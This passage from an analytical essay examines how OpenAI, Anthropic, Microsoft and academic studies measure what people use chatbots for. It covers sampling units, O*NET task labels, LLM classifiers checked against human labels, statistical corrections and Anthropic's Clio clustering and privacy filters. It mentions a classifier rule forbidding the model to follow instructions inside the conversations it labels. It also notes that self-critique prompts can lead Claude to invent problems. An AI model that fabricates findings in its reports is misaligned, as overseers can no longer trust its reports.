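OpenAI doesn't report how many users have opted out of training or how many chats are Temporary Chats. Its rules for Signals exclude deleted conversations but don't mention Temporary Chats. These disappear automatically within 30 days, according to Wigington Intelligence's *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*, so the rule probably removes most of them. People may choose these settings for the requests they consider most private. Suppose health makes up 6% of the messages in a sample and 12% of the missing ones. If a tenth of all messages are missing, the true share is 6.6%, which is close to the sample's figure. If a third are missing, the true share is 8%.

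It is easier to count the users of APIs and agents than to measure the traffic they generate. Codex had about five million weekly users, according to The Next Web, or roughly 0.5% of ChatGPT's more than one billion. But one instruction to an agent can set off a long series of requests to the model, so agents' share of the traffic could be far larger. Anthropic's API sample includes some of this activity, while Signals excludes it entirely.

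The closest figure to an estimate of how many messages include attachments is the share in OpenAI's multimedia category, which was 7.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (*From asking to doing*, 2026). This category combines requests to create images with questions about uploaded images, and it wouldn't capture most documents. If the tenant from the first section uploaded a lease and asked for a summary, the request would probably count as writing. In M365 Copilot, image analysis makes up about 0.5% of prompts, but Counts and colleagues don't report how many prompts came with a file.

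How much people use voice is unknown. None of the 16 data files in the first Signals release separates spoken messages from typed ones, and the Anthropic and Microsoft studies don't report the share of spoken messages either.

The companies break their figures down by country, industry or occupation rather than by language, so the figures show little about use in less common languages. OpenAI had enough data to estimate multimedia use in 126 countries, but a country is a poor proxy for a language. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) found that only 60.7% of WildChat conversations from Australia were in English, while 11.3% were in Persian. Microsoft also excludes EU data, which must remove much of Copilot's traffic in languages such as Finnish and Polish, though nobody outside the company can tell how much.

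### Messages, conversations and users

Even with complete logs, each topic's share would depend on whether the analyst counts messages, conversations or users. Suppose one person sends 90 messages about code in a single conversation, and ten other people each send one message about something else. Coding then makes up 90% of messages but only about 9% of conversations and 9% of users.

OpenAI has used both kinds of count. For its 2025 paper *How People Use ChatGPT*, researchers picked conversations at random and then one message from each, which would put coding at about 9% in this example. For Signals, the company picks messages at random, which would put coding at about 90%. OpenAI says only that the change produces "some variations in reported shares".

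Estimates of the share of ChatGPT use that is for work differ by about ten percentage points. Counts and colleagues cite the 2025 paper's estimate of 27%, while Ma and colleagues take a figure of 37.3% from Signals. Counting messages rather than conversations would raise the share if conversations about work tend to be longer. But the two figures probably also cover different months, so the gap can't be attributed to the unit of counting alone.

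Agents make the choice of unit more important. Anthropic found that a blog post takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, its agent for office work, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent. A count of user messages would give the conversation 13 times the weight of the Claude Code session, although each produced one post. The API data instead gives Claude Code too much weight, because it splits a programming job into many small requests and Anthropic labels each as a separate task.

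Counting tokens would change the statistics again. Among work conversations in chat and Cowork, a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, while building an app uses more than three times as many. Building one app therefore uses at least as many tokens as 15 explanations.

A developer needs shares of messages to predict how many bad replies a model will give, but it needs to know how those messages are spread across users to predict how many people will receive one. None of the three companies' headline shares counts each user once.

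### Matching conversations to work tasks

All three companies use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to describe the work people do with AI. It breaks jobs down at several levels, from about 20,000 specific tasks to 332 "intermediate" activities and 37 general ones. The companies apply it differently:

| | OpenAI Signals | Anthropic Economic Index | M365 Copilot study |
|---|---|---|---|
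| What gets a label | One message, read with up to ten earlier ones | A conversation or API request | A whole conversation |
| Level of O*NET | Intermediate activities | Specific tasks | Intermediate activities |
| Labels for each item | One | One | Every activity found, separately for the user and Copilot |

The companies' methods would label the tenant's conversation in different but defensible ways, and the resulting shares would differ. OpenAI might label the question about repainting "Advise others on legal or regulatory matters" and the email "Prepare legal or regulatory documents". Its American data include these labels for messages unrelated to a job, with work messages in a separate file. Anthropic would match the whole conversation to one task, perhaps a paralegal's. Microsoft would record what the tenant was trying to do, such as negotiate an agreement, and separately what Copilot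 did, such as give legal advice.

Microsoft labels each Copilot conversation twice, once for the user's goals and once for Copilot's actions. Counts and colleagues found an average of 1.68 activities per conversation on the user's side and 3.26 on Copilot's. They split each conversation's weight equally among the activities on each side, so an activity counts for less when it appears alongside others. Some activities were more than ten times as common among Copilot's actions as among users' goals. The share of Copilot use classed as "advising" is therefore hard to interpret unless the report specifies whether advising was the user's goal or Copilot's action.

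Anthropic's use of specific O*NET tasks gives more detail, but many of these tasks combine several activities. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where can AI be used?* that it is often hard to tell which activity applies in a given case.

The occupation attached to a task also may not be the user's own. If a manager asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet, the task will appear in the index under another occupation. When Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their sessions, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Some of that gap may reflect who chose to answer the survey.

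#### Comparing M365 Copilot with ChatGPT

Counts and colleagues compare their results with OpenAI's. They sorted one random prompt per conversation into their own categories of user intent, then matched those categories by hand to OpenAI's topics. They derived some of the categories from WildChat, a public dataset, so its peculiarities can influence even statistics on private traffic. Writing was the most common use of both M365 Copilot and ChatGPT at work. The shares for seeking information and practical guidance were nearly reversed between the two products, with Copilot users seeking information more often.

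They suggest that the reversal occurs because Copilot can search an organisation's own files. That is plausible, since about a third of Copilot's information-seeking prompts concerned the user's company. But the two topics overlap. A question about how to claim travel expenses could go in either, so the manual matching may have produced some of the reversal.

The comparison of technical help is less reliable. Counts and colleagues report 14% for M365 Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT at work, taking the ChatGPT figure from the 2025 paper. Ma and colleagues' figure from Signals for the same ChatGPT category is 13.8%, which nearly removes the difference. The 10% figure comes from a method closer to Microsoft's, because both studies chose one message per conversation, but it is older.

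Trends within one source are more dependable. Between June and September 2025, information requests fell from 38% to 33% of M365 Copilot prompts, while requests to refine text rose from under 22% to 28.5%. This shift could be due to a change in the mix of users, but not to a change in categories. The large gap in work use between M365 Copilot and ChatGPT is also credible, because M365 Copilot is sold to employers and the gap remains large with either of OpenAI's figures.

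### WildChat beside Signals in Australia

Ma and colleagues compared 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia with the global figures in Signals. They reused OpenAI's classifier instructions, which should make the categories more comparable than Microsoft's manual matching did. The results were still far apart:

| Share, per cent | WildChat, Australia | Signals, global |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1 | 37.3 |
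| "Doing" | 74.8 | 39.8 |
| "Asking" | 13.9 | 42.1 |
| Practical guidance | 14.7 | 28.8 |
| Self-expression | 16.7 | 7.5 |

Ma and colleagues suggest that Australians may be especially inclined to use ChatGPT for getting tasks done, but they caution against treating the comparison as nationally representative. Their caution is more convincing than their suggestion, because the two columns differ in who used the chatbot, when they used it and how the researchers sampled them, as well as in country.

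The paper's figures for other countries suggest that WildChat itself explains much of the 23.8-point gap between Australia's work share in WildChat and the global share in Signals. In samples of 8,000 labelled WildChat conversations per country, the work share was 40.9% for the United Kingdom, 51.0% for the United States, 53.0% for Canada and 83.8% for China, all above the global Signals figure. If Australia had matched the United States, more than half of the gap would have remained. OpenAI began publishing country-level data in August 2026, so researchers can now compare Australians in WildChat with Australians in OpenAI's data.

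The apparent trend over time is even less reliable. Self-expression stayed below 10% of the Australian conversations for most of 2023 and 2024, then reached 34% in January 2025 and 60% that June. Ma and colleagues think users may have become more comfortable discussing personal matters with AI. But WildChat received a large number of scripts in those months, especially the role-play template for an online game, and OpenAI's taxonomy classifies role play as self-expression. Ma and colleagues don't describe removing such templates, so scripts seem a more likely cause than a sudden change in Australians' habits.

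The two sources' figures are closer for some kinds of work. Among work conversations, writing accounts for 38.3% in the Australian data and 39.6% in Signals, and technical help accounts for 14.2% and 13.8%. But information seeking is almost twice as common in the Australian data, at 21.2% compared with 11.4% in Signals.

The Australian conversations are more useful as examples of what people ask. Ma and colleagues found 1,288 that explicitly concerned Australia, including warranty disputes under its consumer law and questions about university admission ranks. Only 43 were about housing, enough to suggest some realistic test questions but far too few to estimate how often Australians ask about housing.

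## Labelling conversations with a language model

Ma and colleagues could reuse OpenAI's classifiers because each one is a short set of instructions to a language model. For work use, the model must judge whether the last user message seems related to a job and answer only 1 or 0. The instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of everything else. They also forbid the model to follow any instructions in the conversation, because it might otherwise write the tenant's email instead of labelling the request for it.

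### Writing the categories and the prompt

Researchers often borrow a taxonomy. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella took their 24 topics from Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, as did *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk warnings for chatbot users. Borrowing makes results comparable, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that a taxonomy built for a global product is better at capturing the uses its designers expected than those they didn't.

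Counts and colleagues made their own list of categories for M365 Copilot by merging some that a model had derived from WildChat with others that product managers had suggested. They then refined the classifier's prompt by adding WildChat examples that the classifier had labelled correctly or incorrectly, as long as accuracy improved on one set of conversations without falling on another. They couldn't tune the prompt directly on Copilot conversations because Microsoft doesn't let its researchers read them.

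The next choice is how much of the conversation to include. The tenant's message "shorter" means nothing by itself. But some people use one long chat for many subjects, so including the whole conversation can mislead the model too. As a compromise, OpenAI labels one message and supplies up to ten earlier ones. Counts and colleagues supply three other user messages from the same conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella label the whole conversation from its first five exchanges, so they miss anything the user brings up later. Hicke and Tomlinson include every message but cut the middle out of any longer than 5,000 characters.

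*Safety Nudges* left out the chatbot's replies when labelling conversations, so that the labels would reflect what people wanted and not how the chatbot responded. This is sensible when the replies are long and the requests are short, but it makes a message such as "yes, the second one" impossible to interpret.

A prompt can also force one label or allow several. *Safety Nudges* asked for the dominant purpose of each conversation and used an output format that allowed only answers from the list. In a second round, which sorted some conversations into subtopics, the model could also answer "none". Forcing one label hides mixed conversations, while allowing several gives the model more chances to find something that isn't there. Counts and colleagues looked for any of 332 work activities, then dropped every activity with less than 0.05% of the total because it might consist of false detections.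 Their main dataset kept 169 activities. The cutoff does not remove false detections from the larger categories.

These choices matter less when the categories are broad. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a warm chatbot persona against a neutral one on the platform Agnes AI. They sorted sessions into task execution, socialization and knowledge exploration, once by the opening message and once by the most common purpose in the session. The two methods gave the same label in 93.8% of the 5,778 later sessions to which both assigned a purpose. A 24-topic taxonomy would probably produce more disagreement.

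Changing the model can change the results even if the prompt stays the same. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) used a language model to analyze requests for advice in public chat datasets. When they replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and applied a stricter standard, Opus rejected 7.5% of the prompts they had previously accepted. Rerunning Haiku on 180 prompts, with its randomness setting at zero, changed only two decisions to accept or reject a prompt, so a model can be very consistent with itself and still differ from a better one.

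### Checking the labels against people

Researchers usually check a model's labels by having two people label a sample without seeing the model's answers. Yan and colleagues did this for ShareChat after labelling its messages with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English messages and then settled their disagreements. The model matched the settled labels on 82.0% of the messages. Its macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false detections and weights every category equally, was 76.9%.

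Baek and colleagues also used 100 messages, labelled by one of the researchers and a paid annotator. For Li and colleagues, two trained assistants labelled 1,600 sessions, and a third person settled disagreements.

| What the model labelled | Sample | Agreement between people (kappa) | Model against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a ShareChat message, 24 options | 100 | 0.70 | 82.0% agreement |
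| Topic of an advice request, 25 options | 100 | 0.70 | Kappa 0.55 and 0.57 |
| The same requests, 7 options | 100 | 0.72 | Kappa 0.61 with each person |
| Purpose of an Agnes AI session, 4 options | 1,600 | 0.84 | 83.9% agreement |
| Task completion in WildChat, 3 options | 300 | 0.25 | Kappa 0.29 and 0.12 |

The results for ShareChat and for advice requests are closer than they look. On the 25 topics, Baek and colleagues' model agreed with the two people 58% and 60% of the time, well below the 82% in Yan and colleagues' study. But Baek and colleagues compared their model with each person separately, while Yan and colleagues used labels that two people had settled on together. Such labels contain fewer mistakes and personal preferences, so a model will usually match them more often.

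The samples are also small. With 100 messages, an observed accuracy of 82% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 73% to 88%. A sample of 100 messages also averages only about four for each of the 24 topics, far too few to tell which topics the model confuses.

The model's kappa is about 0.1 below the human one for the seven broad groups and slightly further below for the 25 topics, so Baek and colleagues are generous in describing the model as within the range of human disagreement. The two people chose the same broad group for 76 of the 100 prompts. The model chose a different one for 19 of those 76, so many of its errors were on prompts that people found clear enough to agree on.

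The 83.9% accuracy for Agnes AI may not hold for typical sessions, because Li and colleagues drew equal numbers of sessions from each category so that they could check every category. A quarter of the sample therefore had no real content, compared with about 5% of actual first sessions. Precision, the share of a category's labels that are correct, ranged from 72.3% to 90.5%, so accuracy on typical sessions must lie in that range.

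Some studies do not check their own labels. Hicke and Tomlinson labelled conversations by purpose and subject to compare WildChat with Bing Copilot. They cite kappas of 0.57 and 0.70 from an earlier study that used similar prompts with GPT-4, but they ran their own prompts on the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

#### How OpenAI checked its classifiers

Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI did not read the messages they were studying, so they tested each classifier prompt against human judgments of messages from WildChat. A critic on the blog Thoughtful Technologist objects that the test used only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed.

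The sample of 149 messages is small, but the bigger problem is that it comes from WildChat rather than ChatGPT's own traffic. If a classifier matched human labels on 80% of the messages, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, which is tolerable for a common category. Labelling 10,000 WildChat messages would shrink that margin, but we still wouldn't know how well the classifier performs on ChatGPT's traffic.

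### What disagreement between people reveals

When two careful people disagree, the category itself may be poorly defined. Hicke and Tomlinson's task-completion label is the clearest case. Of the 254 English conversations that both labelled, one judged the task completed in 54% and the other in 83%. In over half of their disagreements, one chose "not completed" and the other "completed". Most of these conversations had no concrete task, such as one where the user types "Hi" and the chatbot asks how it can help.

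The definitions don't cover a conversation without a task, so neither person was wrong. Adding a fourth option, "no task", would probably solve this, but a better model wouldn't. Hicke and Tomlinson treated the label as a rough measure of how concrete the user's task was. On that reading, frequent Copilot users may have had more conversations labelled "completed" simply because they made more specific requests.

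Rewriting or enforcing a rule sometimes improves agreement. When Baek and colleagues labelled whether the chatbot had given a direct answer, one person's kappa with the model was −0.02, slightly worse than chance. That person had interpreted the rule loosely. When they relabelled the same replies under the strict version, kappa rose to 0.33, which is still poor.

Kappa can be low even when a category is well defined. Yan and colleagues asked three people whether a model had correctly identified what users wanted in each conversation. All three gave the same answer 86% of the time, but pairwise kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.53. Kappa was low because the model was nearly always right, which makes agreement by chance likely. It helps to check the raw agreement and the mix of answers before concluding that the definition is at fault.

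Even when two people's labels agree well, the topic shares can remain quite uncertain. In Baek and colleagues' sample, one person put 12 of the 100 prompts under personal decisions and the other put 23. Across the seven groups, the total variation distance between the two people's shares was 18 points, despite a kappa of 0.72. A gap of a few points between two published topic shares may therefore arise because labellers interpreted the definitions differently.

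High agreement doesn't show that a category means what its name suggests, either. The labellers for Agnes AI had a kappa of 0.84, the highest in the table. But Li and colleagues classed requests for translations, poems and stories as "knowledge exploration", and requests for images and videos as "task execution". A reader who took "knowledge exploration" to mean looking for information would overestimate how common that is.

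### How errors distort shares

A classifier's errors affect a common category much less than a rare one. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of conversations in a category that the model correctly puts there. Specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves out. The observed share is made up of the real cases that the model finds and the false positives that it adds:

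observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 30% of conversations are about health, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It correctly labels 27% of all conversations as health and wrongly labels another 0.7%, so the observed share is 27.7%, which is close enough to the true 30% for most purposes.

Now suppose the category is threats of violence, which make up 0.15% of conversations. The same classifier correctly flags 0.135% of all conversations and wrongly flags another 0.9985%, so the observed share is 1.13%, over seven times the true one. Only about one in eight flagged conversations contains a threat. The estimated share is useless even though the classifier labels about 99% of conversations correctly.

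Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen's correction, from epidemiology, rearranges the formula to recover the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed share of 1.13%, this gives (0.01133 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or 0.15%. The correction is exact if the error rates are exact, but a small mistake in the specificity can make it badly wrong. If the specificity is really 98.5%, the observed share will be 1.63%. An analyst who still believes it is 99% will calculate a corrected share of 0.71%, nearly five times the true share. The opposite mistake, assuming 98.5% when the specificity is really 99%, is easier to notice because it gives a negative share.

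Reliably telling those two specificities apart and estimating a rare share well both require a very large number of human labels. Among 1,000 conversations outside the category, we would expect 10 false positives at 99% specificity and 15 at 98.5%, and chance alone often moves such counts by three or four. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points would require about 38,000 labels. Even then, the corrected share would be uncertain by about 0.11 percentage points, which is large when the true share is 0.15%.

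#### Missed cases in a rare category

Missed cases are just as easy to underestimate. Baek and colleagues searched 1.77 million prompts for requests for advice. A filter based on keywords and similarity to examples passed 535,612 of them to a language model, which accepted 16,447, or 0.93% of the total. In a sample of the prompts the filter rejected, 0.4% to 1.6% were requests for advice, depending on the dataset. They describe this as a recall of 98.4% to 99.6%.

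But those percentages are the share of rejected prompts that the filter was right to reject, not recall, which is the share of advice requests that it found. The filter rejected 1.23 million prompts, so error rates of 0.4% to 1.6% would mean that it missed between 4,900 and 19,700 requests. Even if the language model made no mistakes afterwards, the procedure would have found only about 45% to 77% of the requests, and the true share would be 1.2% to 2.0% rather than 0.93%.

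#### Errors and trends

If a classifier's error rates are the same for two groups or periods, its errors make the difference between them look smaller than it is. The observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Labelling errors are therefore unlikely to have created the large gap between WildChat and Copilot in requests for text, unless the classifier's error rates differed between the two datasets.

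The growth of "expressing" in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data shows how hard it is to know whether error rates have stayed the same. This label, for messages that neither ask for information nor request a task, rose from a few per cent of conversations to about a fifth or more in all four countries. When they checked it against human labels, recall was 0.78 but precision was only 0.35, so about two thirds of the conversations given this label didn't belong there. If those figures held for the latest conversations, the observed share would be 2.2 times the true share (0.78 / 0.35), and an observed share of a fifth would mean a true share of about 9%.

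Those error rates can't have applied throughout the period, though. A precision of 0.35 with an observed share of 20% implies that the classifier wrongly labels about 14% of non-expressing conversations as expressing. In the early months it gave that label to only a few per cent of all conversations. Either its false-positive rate rose over time, in which case much of the growth could come from labelling errors, or the conversations used to check the classifier were unlike the rest. Human labels from both the early and the late months would show which explanation is right.

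### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

People can also label a random sample of the same traffic and use it to correct the model's total directly. Prediction-powered inference does this by adding the average gap between the human and model labels to the model's overall share:

corrected share = model's share of all conversations + (people's share of the sample − model's share of the sample)

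In the example about threats, the model flags 1.13% of all conversations. If people label a random 10,000 of them and find 15 threats, while the model flags 113 of the same conversations, the correction is (15 − 113) / 10,000, or −0.98 points. This lowers the estimate to about 0.15%. The method doesn't require knowing the model's sensitivity or specificity in advance.

The method works very well for common categories. With the health classifier above and millions of model labels, it is about as precise as using human labels alone for nearly six times as many conversations. For threats, the basic version is less precise than using the human labels alone. Its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.10 points, compared with 0.04 without the model's labels, because the model makes far more false detections than there are threats. Later versions give less weight to noisy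 labels, which avoids this loss of precision but improves little on human labels alone here.

For rare categories, it's better to have people check some kinds of conversation more often than others. Design-based supervised learning allows this, provided that the analyst knows each conversation's chance of being chosen. For each conversation a person checks, the method subtracts the model's label from the human's, divides the difference by that chance, and adds the result to the model's label. A conversation with a one in 100 chance of selection therefore represents 100 similar conversations.

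If people check 5,000 flagged conversations and 5,000 unflagged ones, they read the same number as before, but the standard error for threats falls to about 0.018 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. The model misses about 15 threats in every 100,000 conversations, so a sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations will probably contain one or none, and each missed threat found represents many others.

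Prediction-powered inference in its basic form needs a random sample of the traffic in question. Design-based supervised learning needs every conversation to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, so an analyst can't check only flagged conversations. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, which would be a poor assumption for task completion. The Rogan-Gladen correction can use error rates measured elsewhere, but only if they carry over to the new traffic.

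As an unsigned blog post about the OpenAI paper points out, the ban on reading messages rules out prediction-powered inference, which requires people to label a random sample. OpenAI could still apply the Rogan-Gladen correction using the classifier's error rates on WildChat, but those rates may differ on its own traffic even if the classifier treats each type of message identically in both places. For example, if the classifier often mistakes role play for emotional conversation, its specificity will be lower where role play is more common. Researchers can instead label chat histories that users have donated, although donors are an unusual group too.

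### Errors that differ by language or user group

Most of these human checks give little evidence about languages other than English. ShareChat contains 95 languages, and about 38% of its conversations aren't in English, but Yan and colleagues checked the topic labels only on English messages. Baek and colleagues restricted their whole study to English, and Hicke and Tomlinson could skip conversations in other languages when they checked task completion.

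A classifier whose error rates differ between groups can show a difference between them where none exists. Suppose 2% of conversations in each of two languages are about self-harm, and the classifier's sensitivity is 90% in both. If its specificity is 99.5% in one language and 98% in the other, the observed shares will be 2.3% and 3.8%. Speakers of the second language will seem to raise the subject over 60% more often. Correcting both figures with one average specificity would not remove the false difference, so each language needs its own human-labelled sample.

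Li and colleagues rightly compared error rates between groups, although the groups were personas rather than languages. Their classifier's error rate was 16.3% for users of the warm persona and 16.0% for users of the neutral one. With 800 sessions in each group, the check could have missed a true difference of about three points. Similar error rates could also come from errors in different directions, for instance if the classifier overcounted socialization in one group and undercounted it in the other. Still, few studies of user traffic compare error rates between groups at all.

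A taxonomy can also suit one country's users better than another's, even when every label is correct. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that translation between Urdu and English was a distinctive use in Pakistan, current affairs in Nigeria and self-reflection in Brazil, while religious questions stood out in both Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's 24 topics merged these uses into generic categories, and even a perfect classifier using those topics would have done the same. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella identified the uses only when they grouped each country's conversations without a fixed list of topics.

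## Clustering and summarising conversations with a language model

A clustering tool doesn't need a list of categories, so it can find uses that a taxonomy's designers never considered. The best-documented clustering tool is Clio, which Anthropic estimated in 2024 could process 100,000 conversations for about $49. Clio discards part of each conversation at every stage, both to make the traffic readable and to protect users.

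### From a conversation to a cluster title

Clio first has a small model, Claude 3 Haiku in the published version, read each conversation and answer a question such as "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" The answer is in English, is at most two sentences long, and omits names, places and other proper nouns. For the tenant with the deposit dispute, it might be "The task is to explain whether a landlord may charge for repainting and to draft an email." This leaves out the spelling, the tone and the three years. Clio can record the language and the number of turns separately.

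Even a fair summary can omit details that a particular study needs. In one WildChat conversation, the user pasted a history question ending in "(1 Point)", which suggests it came from a graded quiz. Clio summarized the conversation as a request to answer multiple-choice questions about the colonies and England. This summary, the first step of the analysis, omitted the point value, which would have been the best clue for a researcher studying cheating.

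Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then chooses k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each conversation goes into exactly one cluster, even if it covers several subjects. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several subjects.

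A larger model reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from each cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a title of up to ten words that should fit most of the cluster. If a use accounts for ten conversations in a cluster of 1,000, there is about a 60% chance that none of them will be among the 50 summaries sampled from that cluster.

Because a large sample produces thousands of clusters, Clio also arranges them in a hierarchy. It groups similar titles, has Claude propose broader headings, merges duplicates, and assigns each cluster to the best heading. The top headings can be very vague. One WildChat user asked for concepts that are real "epistemologically" but not "metaphysically", and another asked about graphics-card use when training a model. Both conversations ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

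Finally, Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a model removes any whose description could identify a person or small group. Analysts see only the remaining titles, descriptions and counts. For safety investigations, Anthropic skips both filters, and a few authorized staff can trace a cluster to its accounts. In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a spam network, which Anthropic banned.

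### What the 94% accuracy figure measures

Anthropic checked the stages separately and then together. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged half of those conversations, so the 93% accuracy on the other half, which was chosen at random, is a better guide to ordinary traffic. Most errors occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the most harmful one.

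Reviewers also checked 5,904 conversations across 183 clusters and found that, on average, 3% of a cluster's conversations didn't clearly belong there. But clusters may still be missing conversations that do belong in them. If half of all deposit disputes had gone into a cluster about writing formal letters, a reviewer reading the deposit cluster wouldn't have noticed.

The researchers needed conversations with known topics for the end-to-end test, so they had Claude write them. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful divided these into narrower subjects and wrote several prompts for each, varying the length, tone and language at random. Claude then continued each conversation as if it were answering a real user. This produced 19,476 conversations, spread evenly over 15 languages.

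Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without access to the categories. The researchers then supplied the 20 category names, and Clio assigned each whole cluster to one. The assigned category matched the one Claude had generated the conversation from in 94% of cases, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

The 94% therefore measures how rarely Clio's small clusters mix broad categories and how well Clio matches those clusters to a list of the categories. It doesn't measure whether Clio would find the categories by itself. When Clio built its own hierarchy from the same conversations, Anthropic judged it only qualitatively. Most of the hierarchy was sensible, but it put many geopolitics questions under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

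Accuracy on real traffic is probably lower. Claude wrote each synthetic conversation from one stated subject, but a real user may leave the subject unstated or change it partway through. Claude models also wrote, summarized and sorted the conversations, so a question that one model wrote as typical of financial planning would be easy for another to classify. The categories averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, about 5% of the set, so the score is almost no evidence of accuracy on rare uses.

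Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar but harder set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, sorted into 18 categories. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness when writing and sorting the conversations, and partly to overlap between categories, which also occurs among real topics.

However, synthetic conversations aren't always easier to describe. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested several privacy-preserving methods by how well a model could answer questions about a dataset from their output. Under the strictest privacy setting, the model answered 71% of questions correctly for a synthetic dataset and 63% for WildChat when it used the output of the paper's own method. With a method that uses a fixed list of categories, it answered 19% correctly for the synthetic dataset and 35% for WildChat. A more direct test of Clio would be to have people sort a few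 thousand WildChat conversations into broad categories and compare Clio's results with theirs.

Anthropic tested privacy with a model that scores how identifiable a text is. The model found private information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, 1.5% of their summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio and concluded that its layered protections are insufficient. Anthropic acknowledged this risk and said it was exploring further safeguards.

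### How Anthropic uses and checks Clio in 2026

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outsiders used it for the first time. The participants were METR, which evaluates AI models, and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each group wrote its own questions and received clusters and counts from about 250,000 conversations, but not the conversations themselves.

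Since the researchers couldn't read Claude's traffic, they first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading clusters on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it and removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions, because they strongly suspected that its wording had made the clusters misleading. A badly worded question that produced plausible clusters would have been harder to spot.

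Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's clusters and failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will hide more of the rare uses.

Anthropic's guidance to the researchers is more cautious than the 94% figure suggests. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with fixed-category classifiers and using clusters to learn what each category contains. It also warns that the published accuracy figures apply only to topics. The original study didn't validate judgments about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the Oxford group is studying.

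### How choices change the clusters

The question put to the summarizer can change which conversations are grouped together. A tenant's terse messages about a deposit dispute would be grouped with other deposit disputes if the question is about the user's task, but with other terse conversations if it is about prompting style.

A question that requires Claude to criticize its own conduct in every conversation can also lead it to invent problems, because it has to report something, however minor. The prompt for naming groups then slightly favours titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which makes the results sound worse. Anthropic warns that legal guidance may be titled "uncredentialed legal advice", which would make the tenant's ordinary question look like a safety problem. Adding a "nothing notable" option to the question reduces the number of invented problems.

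The embedding model and the text it receives determine which conversations count as similar. Clio embeds short English summaries, so requests for the same thing in Hindi and Portuguese can end up in the same group. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead embedded the text of each conversation's first ten exchanges, which keeps more detail but lets language and phrasing influence the groups. They chose a Google model for its quality across languages. A model trained mainly on English would probably have grouped conversations more by language and less by subject.

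The number of clusters, k, sets the level of detail. If k is 1,000, a million conversations form clusters of 1,000 on average, and deposit disputes probably share one with other housing problems. If k is 10,000, the average is 100. Deposit disputes may then get their own cluster, or they may be split between two because Claude summarized some as legal questions and others as requests for letters. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they could help people estimate how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a use is missing because it is rare or because the clusters were too coarse.

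The minimum cluster size can remove a use. Suppose 100 of a million conversations (0.01%) are from people who want to stop taking a prescribed medicine without telling their doctor, and the minimum is 500. If the algorithm correctly gives these conversations their own cluster, the tool deletes it because it is too small. If the algorithm groups them with 900 other questions about medicines, the cluster survives. About five of the 50 summaries used to name it will then concern stopping in secret, but the title will describe the other 90% of the cluster. In both cases, the use is missing from the published list.

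On a service with 100 million conversations a day, people would raise this subject 10,000 times a day. A sample of five million conversations would contain about 500 cases on average, but the count would fall below the minimum almost half the time by chance. A 95% chance of reaching the minimum would require about 5.4 million conversations, even with perfect clustering. A use with 800 cases would also disappear if the algorithm split it into two clusters of 400.

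Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small, which keeps their conversations in the totals but can combine distinct activities. The minimum number of accounts helps in describing what people ask because it removes the output of a lone script, however many requests it sends.

A classifier could search for the question about medicines directly, but somebody would have to think of the question first. False positives would also probably outnumber the real cases, as with threats of violence.

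### The same conversations sorted in two ways

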